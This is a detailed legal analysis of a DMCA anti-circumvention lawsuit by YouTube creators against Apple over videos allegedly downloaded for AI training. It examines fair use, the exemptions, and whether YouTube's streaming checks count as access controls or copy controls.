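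The objection to the injunction was fair, and the creators revised that request in July. Apple acknowledged that the rest of the wording had "no practical effect", and some of it remained in the revised version. In its second motion, Apple pointed out that the creators still accused it of profiting from "its infringement" and still asked for an injunction and damages on that basis. It also objected to their new request that a court impound and destroy the video files. The creators replied that Apple was confusing the grounds for liability with the remedies a court may order.

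Apple also uses the wording to make a more ambitious argument. It suggests that because the creators keep objecting to copying and training, their grievance is about use, and the measures they describe must be copy controls. The stray references to infringement are weak evidence for this, because one download can violate the rules against both infringement and circumvention, and a plaintiff who mentions copying has not conceded that the measures controlled only copying. Apple has better evidence in the passages where the creators say that YouTube built its measures to "impede the downloading" of videos, because those passages describe what the measures do.

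Apple's insistence on separating the claims also limits its own defense. In its first motion, Apple called section 1201 "use-agnostic" and argued that what happens to a work after circumvention is irrelevant. If that is right, Apple cannot easily defend the alleged downloads by pointing to what it did with the videos.

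## Why fair use does not answer the claim

Fair use is the usual defense in suits over AI training, but Apple has not yet raised it, and none of its three grounds for dismissal relies on it. Most courts that have considered the question agree that a fair use does not excuse the circumvention that made it possible. But the Ninth Circuit left the question open in *MDY*, so Apple could still try the defense when it answers the complaint.

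### The argument step by step

To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh four factors listed in section 107 of the Copyright Act: its purpose and character, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor they often ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character. The case against extending the fair use defense to circumvention has four steps:

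1. Fair use establishes that a particular use of a work is not infringement.
2. Circumvention is a different act from using the work, and the violation is complete once someone has got past the access control.
3. Apart from a set of specific exemptions, nothing in section 1201 excuses circumvention because the person had a lawful use in mind.
4. A lawful purpose therefore does not excuse circumvention.

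If a critic steals a novel from a shop and quotes it in a review, the quotation is still fair use, but that is no defense to a charge of theft.

Step 2 is sound in California because *MDY* treats circumvention as a wrong separate from infringement. A program that downloads a YouTube video satisfies the server's checks and saves the data as it arrives, so there may be no gap between the circumvention and the copying. The argument requires only that the two acts be distinct, which they are even when they happen almost together.

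Step 3 needs more support. Even if circumvention and infringement are different wrongs, fair use could excuse both, just as self-defense can excuse both assault and homicide. In a footnote in *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit left open whether fair use might be a defense to a violation of section 1201, because MDY had not claimed that its customers were making fair use of the game. The Federal Circuit had left the same question open in *Chamberlain*.

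### What section 1201(c)(1) preserves

The best textual argument against step 3 comes from section 1201(c)(1), which the Federal Circuit relied on in *Chamberlain*. A defendant could argue that section 1201 is not supposed to affect fair use, but that a ban on circumvention for a fair use does affect it, because the user can no longer make that use in the same way.

The grammar of section 1201(c)(1) gives some support to a fair use defense against the circumvention claim. In the phrase "rights, remedies, limitations, or defenses to copyright infringement", the words "to copyright infringement" fit "defenses" but not "rights" or "limitations", so Congress may have meant to preserve copyright's limitations generally and not just defenses in infringement suits. Fair use is one of those limitations, as the heading of section 107 makes clear. But section 107 limits the copyright owner's exclusive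 rights, which do not include control over access. Even if the phrase is read broadly, section 1201(c)(1) preserves a limit on rights that the creators are not asserting.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, rejected the broad reading. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, on his website. Eight film studios sued him under the ban on circumvention tools. Corley argued that section 1201(c)(1) allows people to decrypt a film in order to make fair use of it. The judges found this implausible, writing that the DMCA "does not concern itself with the use of those materials after circumvention has occurred".

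Under the Second Circuit's reading, section 1201(c)(1) still lets someone who obtained a film through unlawful circumvention plead fair use if the studio also sues for infringement. That person could therefore win the infringement case but lose the circumvention case over the same film.

The judges also thought that Corley had exaggerated the harm to fair use. A critic can discuss a film, quote its screenplay, or record the screen with a camcorder. They wrote that fair use has never guaranteed access to a work so that someone can copy it by a preferred technique or in its original format. Someone critiquing a YouTube video can also film the screen. Filming would be an impractical way to collect three million videos for training, but on the reasoning in *Corley*, that inconvenience would not give Apple a right to the files.

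*Corley* does not bind Judge Seeborg. Corley was also distributing a tool, so he did not claim to be making fair use of any film himself. A defendant who had circumvented a measure for a plainly fair use would be more sympathetic. But section 1201(c)(1) applies to all of section 1201, and it would be odd if its meaning changed depending on whether the claim concerned a tool or the act of circumvention.

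Judges in Apple's home federal district have taken a similar view of circumvention tools. In *RealNetworks v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2009), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel blocked sales of a program for copying DVDs, even though she accepted that a customer's personal backup might be fair use. No federal appeals court appears to have excused an act of circumvention on the ground that the later use was fair.

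The statute's exemptions also suggest that fair use is not a defense to bypassing an access control. Congress wrote narrow exemptions for libraries, security testing and several other activities, many of which would often be fair use. It attached detailed conditions to them, which would be largely pointless if anyone making a fair use could bypass the control. Apple could still ask the Ninth Circuit to recognize the defense, but it would have to explain why Congress wrote the exemptions.

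### What Apple could have argued in an infringement case

An infringement suit would probably have depended on fair use, and American courts disagree on how the doctrine applies to AI training. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the question was still unsettled on 5 November 2026.

The first two rulings on generative AI came from the Northern District of California, where the creators are suing Apple. Both judges ruled in June 2025, two days apart, according to Ohio State University Libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on authors' books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis describes as the largest known copyright payout in US history. Anthropic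 had won on the training itself, so it paid for how it had obtained and kept the books.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the Llama models. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he considered the training highly transformative, so the authors needed a decisive win on market harm, and that they had no evidence of such harm. However, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the ruling as holding that such training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of poor lawyering on the other side. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that the authors later asked for permission to appeal before the end of the case. Contreras listed no such appeal in late July 2026, when a trial on other issues was still to come.

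Alsup and Chhabria disagreed most sharply about competition from a model's output. Chhabria thought a flood of AI-written books could harm the market for human-written books, even if no AI-written book copied a particular human-written one. Alsup compared that complaint to objecting to schools teaching children to write. The creators would have needed something like Chhabria's view, because a video model is more likely to compete with their channels in general than to reproduce one of their golf lessons.

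The Third Circuit, the only appeals court to have ruled so far, sided with the copyright owner in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a startup, used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to build a rival legal search tool. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, rejected Ross's fair use defense, reversing part of his own earlier decision. The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026 in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

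The Third Circuit's decision would not have settled an infringement case against Apple, and its rulings do not bind California courts. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed to several differences from the suits over language models. Ross's tool did not generate text, the headnotes involved little creativity, and Ross competed directly with Westlaw. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

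More rulings are on the way:

- In the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge seemed open to fair use at a hearing on 21 October 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.
- In New York, OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment in the combined copyright cases against them.
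- In the authors' suit against Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, the court has moved the summary judgment hearing from 30 October to 18 December, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

In the last two cases, outside groups are arguing over whether the source of a copy should affect fair use. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, wants the court to count the knowing use of pirated material heavily against OpenAI. EFF, a digital rights group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, oppose such a rule in the Databricks case (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, 2026). They argue that downloading a work for a transformative purpose is itself transformative, even if the source is unauthorized. They also note that Alsup expressed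 doubts about pirated copies but did not base his decision on a general rule against them. The Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that knowing use of pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use without being decisive.

Apple would therefore have had a reasonable but uncertain fair use defense to an infringement claim. It could have argued that training is transformative and challenged each creator to prove lost income. Under section 1201(a), the creators can win without persuading the court that training was not fair use or that the source of a copy matters to fair use.

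### Exemptions and the three-yearly rulemaking

Congress knew that section 1201(a) would apply to some people with lawful purposes. Ted Entertainment cites a House committee report on this point in its August brief and argues that Congress addressed the problem through exemptions. Some exemptions are permanent and appear in section 1201 itself, including those for law enforcement, encryption research, security testing and certain efforts to make computer programs work together. A nonprofit library may also bypass an access control to decide whether to buy a work, but it may keep the copy only as long as it needs to make that decision.

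Congress left other exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who considers new ones every three years:

1. People who want an exemption petition the Copyright Office, describing the works and the uses they have in mind.
2. Supporters and opponents submit evidence, and the Office may hold hearings.
3. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults an agency of the Commerce Department and sends the Librarian a recommendation.
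4. The Librarian decides which users and classes of works to exempt for the next three years.

Petitioners must show that the ban is harming, or is likely to harm, their ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of works. They usually do this by arguing that their use is fair. The Librarian also considers whether the works are available in other ways, the effect on teaching, research and criticism, and the effect on the market for the works. Fair use is relevant to section 1201(a), but petitioners have to argue it in advance for a whole category of users, and a company cannot raise it for the first time after being sued.

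An exemption is narrower than a fair use defense. It expires after three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews it, and it does not protect against an infringement claim. The Librarian cannot exempt the sale or distribution of tools, so a person allowed to bypass an access control may have no lawful supplier for the software needed to do it.

Before the Copyright Office published its 2017 report on section 1201, some commenters asked it to make exemptions easier to get for measures that control both access and copying. The Office resisted. In a passage that Ted Entertainment quotes, it replied that the law protects "the integrity of access controls even where prohibited conduct would not be infringing". YouTube's measures could fall into this category, so the refusal matters to anyone who might seek an exemption for YouTube videos.

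No current exemption covers what the creators accuse Apple of doing. The closest one allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, on films and other videos, but only by researchers at nonprofit universities for scholarly research and teaching. The university must own its copies or hold a license with no time limit, keep the collection secure, and have obtained the videos on disc or as digital downloads. A company that collected YouTube streams to build a video model would fail nearly every condition.

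The Librarian could in principle exempt commercial training. The statute does not confine exemptions to nonprofit users, and one current exemption allows documentary makers, many of whom work commercially, to use short film clips. But petitioners would have to show that commercial training is likely to be noninfringing, which courts are still disputing. They would also have to show that the ban on circumvention prevents such training. Opponents would answer that AI companies can buy licenses, and the Copyright Alliance already argues that a robust licensing market for training exists.

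The Copyright Office seems to treat causation strictly. In 2024, it advised against an exemption requested by researchers who test generative AI systems for bias and other flaws, because the evidence did not show that section 1201 was what held them back. In any case, a new exemption would come too late for Apple. The next set is due in October 2027 and will apply only to later conduct, while the alleged downloads date from 2024 or earlier.

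### The First Amendment challenge

If the exemptions are too narrow to leave room for fair use, a court could find that the anti-circumvention law violates the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has described fair use as one of copyright law's built-in protections for free speech. Matthew Green, a computer security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an inventor who wanted to sell a device for editing high-definition video, made that argument in *Green v. Department of Justice*.

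They asked the courts to strike down the bans on circumvention and circumvention tools altogether, arguing that the bans suppress too much legitimate speech, including criticism and research that depend on copying. They also called the rulemaking a prior restraint, a system in which people need official permission to speak.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected both arguments in 2024. To have a law struck down as too broad, challengers must show that it has many unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. The judges held that Green and Huang had not shown this. Section 1201 has many ordinary applications against piracy. The court did not regard the rulemaking as a prior restraint either. The Librarian makes general rules for classes of works and users and does not inspect individual documentaries or articles before release.

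Green and Huang challenged the law as a whole, so their defeat does not prevent someone else from arguing that it is unconstitutional as applied to a specific project. A scholar who needed a few seconds of protected video and had no other way to get them would have a stronger argument than a company accused of downloading millions of videos for a commercial product.

### The dispute over platform control

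Critics of section 1201(a) accept that fair use still exists in law but believe that it will matter less and less in practice. McCarthy argued this in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, after the ruling in *Cordova v. Huneault*, an earlier lawsuit over YouTube's rolling cipher. McCarthy argues that modern websites deliver almost everything through some mix of signed addresses, changing tokens, encryption, bot detection and rate limits. If courts treat these ordinary measures as access controls, a great deal of routine data collection becomes circumvention.

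The objection is partly about who makes the rules. Congress and the courts decide what counts as fair use, but YouTube's engineers could turn a lawful way of collecting public videos into a possible DMCA violation by adding a token to the player's file requests, even though neither copyright law nor the videos had changed. McCarthy criticizes the *Cordova* court for not looking for a limiting principle. He thinks courts should look for one even where, as in California, they do not require a link between circumvention and infringement.

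McCarthy's account leaves out one limit in the statute. An access control needs the copyright owner's authority, so YouTube's preferences alone are not enough. But this limit is weak if a court accepts uploading a video as authorization, because every creator on YouTube has done that.

The exemptions do little for three of the groups that critics worry about:

| Use of a YouTube video | Closest current exemption | Why it may not help |
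|---|---|---|
| Reaction or commentary video | Short clips for criticism or comment, mainly in documentaries and noncommercial videos | Many reaction channels earn advertising revenue |
| Academic study of a large collection | Text and data mining by researchers at nonprofit universities | It covers discs and downloads that the university owns or licenses without a time limit |
| Archiving a video before its owner deletes it | Preservation copies made by libraries, archives and museums | It covers damaged or deteriorating discs |

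Reaction videos are the most immediate concern. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* (2026) reported that, after *Cordova*, creators who download clips with stream-ripping tools may face liability even though anyone can watch the originals for free. They can still record their screens, with some loss of quality and convenience.

In 2017 Ethan and Hila Klein, who own Ted Entertainment, successfully defended a New York copyright suit, *Hosseinzadeh v. Klein*, in which the judge held that their critical reaction to another YouTuber's video was fair use. Under the theory their company is now pursuing against Apple, a channel in the same position could win on fair use and still owe damages under section 1201(a) if it had obtained its clips by getting past the rolling cipher.

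Researchers and archivists have fewer alternatives. Nobody can study a million videos by filming a screen, and a video may disappear before an archivist gets permission to copy it. Fear of liability could affect them more than actual lawsuits, since a university's lawyers may refuse to approve a project even if nobody has complained about it.

The creators reply that weaker protection would also harm the public. Ted Entertainment argues that if section 1201(a) did not protect the files behind a free stream, owners "would never make their works available for on-demand streaming".

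Saying that creators would "never" release their work without this protection is too strong. They uploaded enormous numbers of videos to YouTube before any court had ruled on the rolling cipher, and most depend on large audiences, so withholding their work would hurt them more than scraping does. The threat to withhold work is also irrelevant to much of the streaming market, because a subscription service that requires a password and encrypts its films would still have an access control under Apple's narrower reading of the statute.

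The creators have a better argument about payment. They allege that scraping a video produces no advertising revenue, no share of Premium subscriptions and no view count. Infringement law gives little practical protection to a creator who has not registered the video. Some creators might respond by moving more work behind paywalls, where the legal protection is clearer. That would leave fewer public videos for the researchers and critics who want freer access to them. Neither side has shown how many creators would do this.

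## Access controls and copy controls

The creators' claim can succeed only if YouTube's measures control access, since section 1201 does not prohibit defeating a copy control. Apple compares the measures to the glass around a museum painting, which lets visitors look but not copy. The creators compare them to the encryption on a DVD, which the Ninth Circuit treated as an access control even though anyone with a DVD player could watch the film. Judge Seeborg let the case continue in October, which means he did not accept Apple's argument, but Apple can raise it again once there is evidence.

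### Why Congress banned only one of the two acts

Copy controls, which Duke Law calls "rights controls", protect a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. A 2017 Copyright Office report that Apple quotes gives the example of software that stops people from copying an e-book after downloading it. A reader who defeats that software does not violate section 1201, but a company that sells a program for defeating it does.

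Congress did not ban the act of circumventing copy controls, partly because copyright law already prohibited unlawful copying and partly because some copying is fair use. A ban would have stopped people from making lawful copies of works they had already obtained. Fair use had never entitled anyone to gain unauthorized access to a work, so banning the circumvention of access controls took less away from the public. The Copyright Office gave this explanation in its December 1998 summary of the DMCA, which Apple cites.

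A federal judge in California applied the distinction in *United States v. Elcom* (2002), a prosecution of a Russian company that sold software for removing restrictions on Adobe e-books. He let the prosecution go ahead because the company was selling a tool, but noted that bypassing use restrictions is not itself unlawful, so a customer who removed them from a purchased e-book would not have violated section 1201.

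In practice, the ban on tools leaves most people with little freedom to defeat copy controls, since few can write the necessary software themselves, although a technology company can. If YouTube's measures are copy controls, someone who distributes yt-dlp in the United States may be violating section 1201(b), while a company that only uses it to download millions of videos is not. That result would be strange, but it follows from how Congress wrote the statute.

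### The opaque box and the glass box

In its July brief, Apple argues in four steps that YouTube's measures are copy controls:

1. An access control keeps people from experiencing a work in any way until they get past it, like an opaque black box around a painting.
2. A copy control leaves the work open to view but limits what people can do with it, like a glass box that lets visitors see the painting but not put it through a photocopier.
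3. Anyone can watch the creators' videos on YouTube, and watching a video is access to it.
4. YouTube's measures therefore limit only what people do with videos they can already reach. Mainly they limit downloading, which is a form of copying.

Apple borrows another comparison from *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise. In this comparison, section 1201(a) deals with breaking into a house, and section 1201(b) deals with violating the "house rules" once inside. On this view, a person who downloads a public YouTube video has come in through the front door and then broken a rule.

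The creators object that neither box appears in section 1201 or in the cases interpreting it. They also argue that YouTube's measures would meet Apple's definition of a black box. According to their complaint, the server does not send video, even to an ordinary viewer, without a correctly transformed signature and a valid token.

Apple relies heavily on a Senate committee report that the Ninth Circuit quoted in *MDY*. The committee described a measure that "does nothing to prevent access to the plain text of the work" but prevents copying. "Plain text" is a term from cryptography for the readable, unencrypted form of a message. Only section 1201(b) would apply to a tool for defeating such a measure, and the Ninth Circuit concluded that sections 1201(a) and 1201(b) are not interchangeable. Apple argues that a public video is already in plain text. But the committee's measure did nothing to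 prevent access, and the creators allege that YouTube's measures do prevent some access, because a request that fails them gets no video. The passage supports Apple's rule but does not establish that the rule applies to YouTube.

Apple also quotes Marybeth Peters, who headed the Copyright Office while Congress considered the DMCA. She told a House subcommittee in 1997 that section 1201(b) might cover "a technology that blocks users from downloading copies", which is close to how Apple describes YouTube's measures. But Apple also quotes her testimony that an owner could publish a work "while controlling the conditions under which others are allowed to see it". A requirement to watch in YouTube's player, with its advertisements, could be one of those conditions.

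The most specific remark about streaming comes from *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a 2004 decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for four states including Ohio and Michigan. Lexmark, a printer maker, had sued a company whose chips let rival toner cartridges work in its printers. To explain section 1201(b), the judges gave the example of streaming media that people can watch but cannot download as a permanent copy. This is almost exactly Apple's argument, but the remark was an aside, written before YouTube existed, and it does not bind a California court. The judges had no reason to consider a streaming server that checks each player before sending anything.

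Another part of *Lexmark* helps the creators. According to Stanford CIS (2004), the Sixth Circuit read "access" to a computer program as including "the ability to obtain a copy of the work". The creators' August brief cites a dictionary for the same point. If this reading applies to video, a measure that keeps people from obtaining a YouTube file controls access, even if they can watch the video. But the court was defining access to software, so its definition may not carry over.

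*Hattler v. Ashton*, an April 2017 ruling by a federal district court in California, is the case closest to Apple's position. The judge dismissed a section 1201(a) claim because nobody disputed that the works were open to the public, and wrote that the provision does not cover technologies that permit access but restrict copying. Ted Entertainment answers that the plaintiff in *Hattler* never said what the technological measures were, or that users had to deal with them before reaching his works. That makes the ruling a weak precedent for a case about five identified measures. The decision was also unpublished and came four months before the Ninth Circuit's ruling on DVDs.

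Apple also cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that scraping a public website is not like breaking and entering. But the court was interpreting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which is worded differently. The court had already declined to rely on cases about that law when it interpreted section 1201(a) in the DVD case.

Udio, an AI music company, also made the copy-control argument when Sony sued it, but failed to get the claim dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).

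### Disney v. VidAngel

*Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. VidAngel, Inc.* (Judge Hurwitz, 2017), a Ninth Circuit opinion about encrypted film discs, is the creators' main precedent. VidAngel ran a streaming service that let people watch films without the parts they found objectionable. It bought several DVDs or Blu-ray discs of each title and kept them in a locked vault. It used a program called AnyDVD HD to decrypt one disc per title, copied the film to a computer, cut it into segments and tagged the segments for more than 80 kinds of content.

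A customer "bought" a disc for $20, chose at least one filter, streamed the film and sold the disc back. VidAngel refunded the $20 less $1 per night, or $2 per night for high definition. Nearly all customers (99.6%) sold their titles back, on average within five hours, and VidAngel had shipped only four discs to buyers. It was in effect a $1 streaming service, and it offered some new films, including *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, before any licensed service could rent them out.

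Disney, Lucasfilm, Twentieth Century Fox and Warner Bros. encrypted their discs and let licensed manufacturers build players that could decrypt a disc for playback but not for copying. Customers could therefore watch a film without having the decryption keys. The studios sued VidAngel for infringement and circumvention. Judge André Birotte, who would later rule on these creators' similar suit against Snap, ordered VidAngel to stop while the case continued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order.

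VidAngel's defenses resembled Apple's. VidAngel argued that anyone who buys a disc has the studios' permission to decrypt it for viewing. Hurwitz replied that permission to watch a film does not include permission to decrypt it, and that buyers were allowed to watch only on a licensed player.

VidAngel also argued that the encryption was a use control rather than an access control, because the studios accepted customers decrypting discs to watch them and objected only when someone decrypted a disc to copy it. Hurwitz rejected this argument because nothing in the statute prevents one measure from controlling both access and use.

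Finally, VidAngel compared itself to someone given the key to a locked room who goes in only to take a photograph. Hurwitz answered that VidAngel never had the keys, because only authorized players receive them. He saw nothing in the DMCA's history suggesting that a measure stops being an access control "simply because there are authorized ways to access" the works.

The ruling largely defeats the simplest version of Apple's argument, that a work the public may watch cannot have an access control. It also weakens some of the older cases in Apple's brief. In one of them, a California district court dismissed a section 1201(a) claim over copied DVDs in 2012 because the University of California already had lawful access to the discs.

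But VidAngel had conceded that the encryption was an access control. It raised the use-control argument for the first time on appeal, and Hurwitz rejected it "even assuming" that VidAngel had not waited too long. The panel was also reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it had to decide only whether the studios were likely to win. Its reading of the statute still ordinarily binds district judges in the circuit, so they must accept that one measure can control both access and copying. But *VidAngel* gives little guidance on how to decide whether a disputed measure controls access at all. Apple uses this gap to argue that a measure with both functions must still keep people from the work, for example by encrypting it, before it limits copying.

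Hurwitz's treatment of the legislative history is less convincing than his reading of the text. He quoted the House report's phrase about "authorized access to a copy of a work" as evidence that Congress expected some circumventers to have authorized access. But he did not discuss the rest of the sentence, which appears to protect such people even if they then defeat further measures. Apple relies on the whole sentence. Even so, if the sentence did not save VidAngel, it is unlikely to save Apple, because it fits VidAngel better. Someone who buys a DVD has a copy, while someone who streams a YouTube video normally does not.

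VidAngel also warned that companies could use combined measures to block lawful copying. The Library of Congress had acknowledged in 2000 that such measures might undermine Congress's decision to treat access and use differently. Hurwitz pointed out that the Library had said in the same document that Congress probably knew about DVD encryption when it passed the DMCA, and that DVD encryption was already a combined measure. This is a good answer for DVDs, but it is less complete for a free website, where nearly everyone already has permission to watch and the measures may mainly prevent copying.

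### What YouTube's terms allow

In *VidAngel*, permission to watch a film did not include permission to decrypt it. The creators say YouTube's terms of service make a similar distinction. When creators upload a video, they license other users to "access content through YouTube's services". Apple quotes this as proof that the creators gave the public access. The creators respond that the license covers only viewing through YouTube, because it also denies users any right to use the content "independent of the Service".

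Apple adds that access is "notably absent" from the uses the terms prohibit. That is true of the list Apple quotes, which covers scraping, unauthorized downloading, bulk extraction and other data mining. But Ted Entertainment quotes another passage of the terms, which prohibits users from accessing, reproducing or downloading any content except as the service expressly authorizes, or with written permission from YouTube and, if applicable, the rights holder. The creators therefore have the better reading of the terms.

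YouTube's terms of service are a contract, not a technological measure. Apple cites *Lasica v. AOL*, a tentative 2015 order about a photograph that AOL had copied from Flickr, allegedly in violation of its license. The judge thought that a person with lawful access to a work does not violate section 1201 by using it in a prohibited way. The creators argue that their case is different because the photographer had identified only a license and no measure controlling access to the picture. By the same logic, YouTube's terms cannot turn a copy control into an access control. The terms help the creators prove that Apple acted without permission, but only if the creators first show that YouTube's measures control access.

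### The work and the file

The two sides agree that anyone may watch a public YouTube video, but they disagree about whether someone who watches it has access to everything that section 1201(a) protects. That provision covers access to "a work", and the Copyright Act distinguishes a work from its copies, which are the material objects that contain it, such as discs or hard drives. A film, for example, is one work even if millions of copies contain it.

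Apple argues that someone who watches a video on YouTube has accessed the work, so a measure that keeps them from the underlying file protects only a copy. Apple also relies on the creators' amended complaint, which says that the works are not "files" distinct from the works themselves. Apple argues that if the video and the file are the same work, the public already has access to both.

Ted Entertainment says this sentence had a different purpose, to rule out any suggestion that Apple had taken something other than copyrighted works. It argues that copies of the same work can have different conditions of access. It also points out that Congress wrote "access" rather than "view" or "watch", and cites Merriam-Webster's definition of access as including the "freedom or ability to obtain or make use of something".

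The word "work" favors Apple, but Apple's argument goes too far if seeing a work in one place counts as access to it everywhere. A password on an online novel would then stop being an access control because a public library has the book, and the encryption on a DVD would stop being one once a television station broadcast the film. In *VidAngel* the studios distributed their films through cinemas, discs, downloads, rentals and subscription services, and Hurwitz still treated the encryption on the discs as an access control. A court has to look at a particular route to the work and what a person needs to use that route.

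The creators' dictionary argument has the opposite problem. If access includes being able to obtain any copy, nearly every copy control is also an access control, because a measure that stops people from saving a copy stops them from obtaining one. The words "make use of" are broader still. The creators' reading would extend the ban on circumvention to much of what Congress deliberately left out, even though the Ninth Circuit said in *MDY* that courts should not make either provision superfluous.

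A better test is whether a person must get past the measure to receive the work or only to do more with it afterwards. A password must be entered before the reader receives anything, while a restriction on copying an e-book takes effect after the book is on the reader's device. The creators allege that the rolling cipher, session-bound links and proof-of-origin tokens all take effect before the server sends any video, and that they apply to viewers as well as downloaders. If so, all three control access even if "the work" means only the video as people see it, and the creators don't need to treat the file as separate.

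This approach also fits how streaming works. The server's checks determine which software receives the video, and YouTube's player then limits copying by discarding the data it receives.

Apple can answer that YouTube adopted the checks to prevent downloading, as the creators allege. But the statute defines an access control by what a measure requires "in the ordinary course of its operation", not by why someone built it. Apple's stronger objection is that the measures don't meet this definition because they require nothing from an ordinary viewer.

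### Three test cases

The competing readings of "access" give different results for a DVD, a painting under glass and an unofficial video player:

| Act | Access means being able to see the work | Access includes obtaining the file or object | Access means receiving the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypting a DVD to copy the film | Circumvention | Circumvention | Circumvention |
| Removing the glass from a painting on display to copy it | Not circumvention | Possibly circumvention | Not circumvention |
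| Watching a public YouTube video in an unofficial player that imitates YouTube's, without saving it | Not circumvention | Circumvention | Circumvention |

The DVD is the easiest case of an access control because nobody can watch the film until something decrypts it. YouTube is similar in several ways. The public may watch through approved software, the software meets the technical requirements automatically, and the owner has not agreed to the use of other software. If a DVD's encryption controls access even though the player decrypts the disc automatically, it is hard to see why YouTube's technical requirements would not control access just because its player meets them automatically.

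The comparison to DVDs is imperfect because a DVD's content is itself encrypted, so a copy of the encrypted data can't be watched without the keys. Anyone who obtains a YouTube file can play it in ordinary software. The closest thing to a DVD on YouTube is a video that a Premium subscriber saves for offline viewing. The creators allege that YouTube encrypts these saved videos, but Apple notes that the creators do not accuse it of taking them.

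The lack of encryption does not defeat the creators' claim, because YouTube keeps the file on its own servers and can refuse to send it. A DVD buyer already has all the data, so only encryption can keep the film from an unlicensed player. This difference matters more to whether Apple "descrambled" or "decrypted" a work than to whether anything restricted Apple's access to the video.

A more serious difference is that YouTube sends the routine for solving its rolling cipher to every browser that opens a video, while the organizations that license DVD encryption give keys only to manufacturers who accept their technical and security conditions. Apple could say that, unlike VidAngel, it received the key along with the rest of the public. The creators would have to argue that YouTube supplies the routine only for use in its own player, and that running it elsewhere exceeds that permission.

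The creators' dictionary definition treats access as the ability to obtain something. On that definition, the glass over a museum painting could be an access control, because it keeps visitors from obtaining the canvas. That seems wrong, because visitors can see the whole painting through the glass. But the glass is also a poor match for what the creators allege about YouTube. A closer comparison is a museum that keeps the painting behind a locked door and lends every visitor a free device that opens the door but cannot take photographs. Someone who built another device to open the door would have got past an access control, even though the museum would have let them in.

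The two sides differ most clearly over the unofficial player, because it involves no copying beyond what any playback requires. Apple's reading would allow it, since the viewer sees only what YouTube shows everyone. The creators say it is circumvention, and *VidAngel* gives them some support. Hurwitz said that a person who decrypts a disc on an unlicensed player just to watch it may not have infringed copyright but has still circumvented the encryption. This makes the creators' theory consistent, but it also means that people who use an unofficial app to watch free videos without ads may be violating federal law.

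An early streaming case, *RealNetworks v. Streambox* (2000), involved both kinds of measure. RealNetworks' server checked that a request came from the company's own player before sending a file. A separate setting in each file controlled whether the player let the user save a copy. Streambox sold a program that imitated the player to pass the server's check and then ignored the setting. A federal judge in Seattle found that the check was probably an access control and the setting probably a copy control. Neither side cites the case in its brief, and it does not bind Judge Seeborg. But proof-of-origin tokens, as the creators describe them, work much like RealNetworks' check, since they also verify that a request comes from an approved player before the server sends anything.

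## When a measure "effectively controls" access

A person who clicks on a YouTube link sees the video start and does not notice the server checking anything. Apple's second argument for dismissal starts from this. It says that YouTube's measures do not "effectively control" access, because in the ordinary course the public does not have to do anything about them. Congress defined the phrase in section 1201(a)(3)(B), and the creators must satisfy every part of the definition:

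| Words of the definition | What the creators must show |
|---|---|
| "in the ordinary course of its operation" | The measure does this when it works normally, not by accident |
| "requires" | Nobody gets the work without it |
| "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" | A person or a machine supplies data or carries out a step |
| "with the authority of the copyright owner" | The owner agreed to the arrangement |
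| "to gain access to the work" | The step comes before access |

A measure can "effectively" control access even if it is easy to defeat. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, the trial decision that the Second Circuit upheld in *Corley*, the judge held that DVD encryption qualified even though programmers had already broken it. Apple accepts that the judge looked at how the technology functions, not how often it succeeds. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *MDY* that a measure need not be "strong or circumvention-proof". The allegation that a free program can get past the rolling cipher therefore does not help Apple.

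Apple argues for three conditions that the definition does not state: the measure must be "the only gate" to the work, the gate must start out closed, and every user must do something to open it. Apple draws these conditions from court decisions, which support some of them better than others.

### Whether the viewer has to do anything

Apple argues that a user must perform "some affirmative act such as entering a password". But the statutory definition covers "a process or a treatment" as well as information, and it does not specify who or what must apply them. Software can apply a process or treatment without anyone noticing. DVD encryption, which Apple itself uses as its model of an access control, does not require the user to perform any such act.

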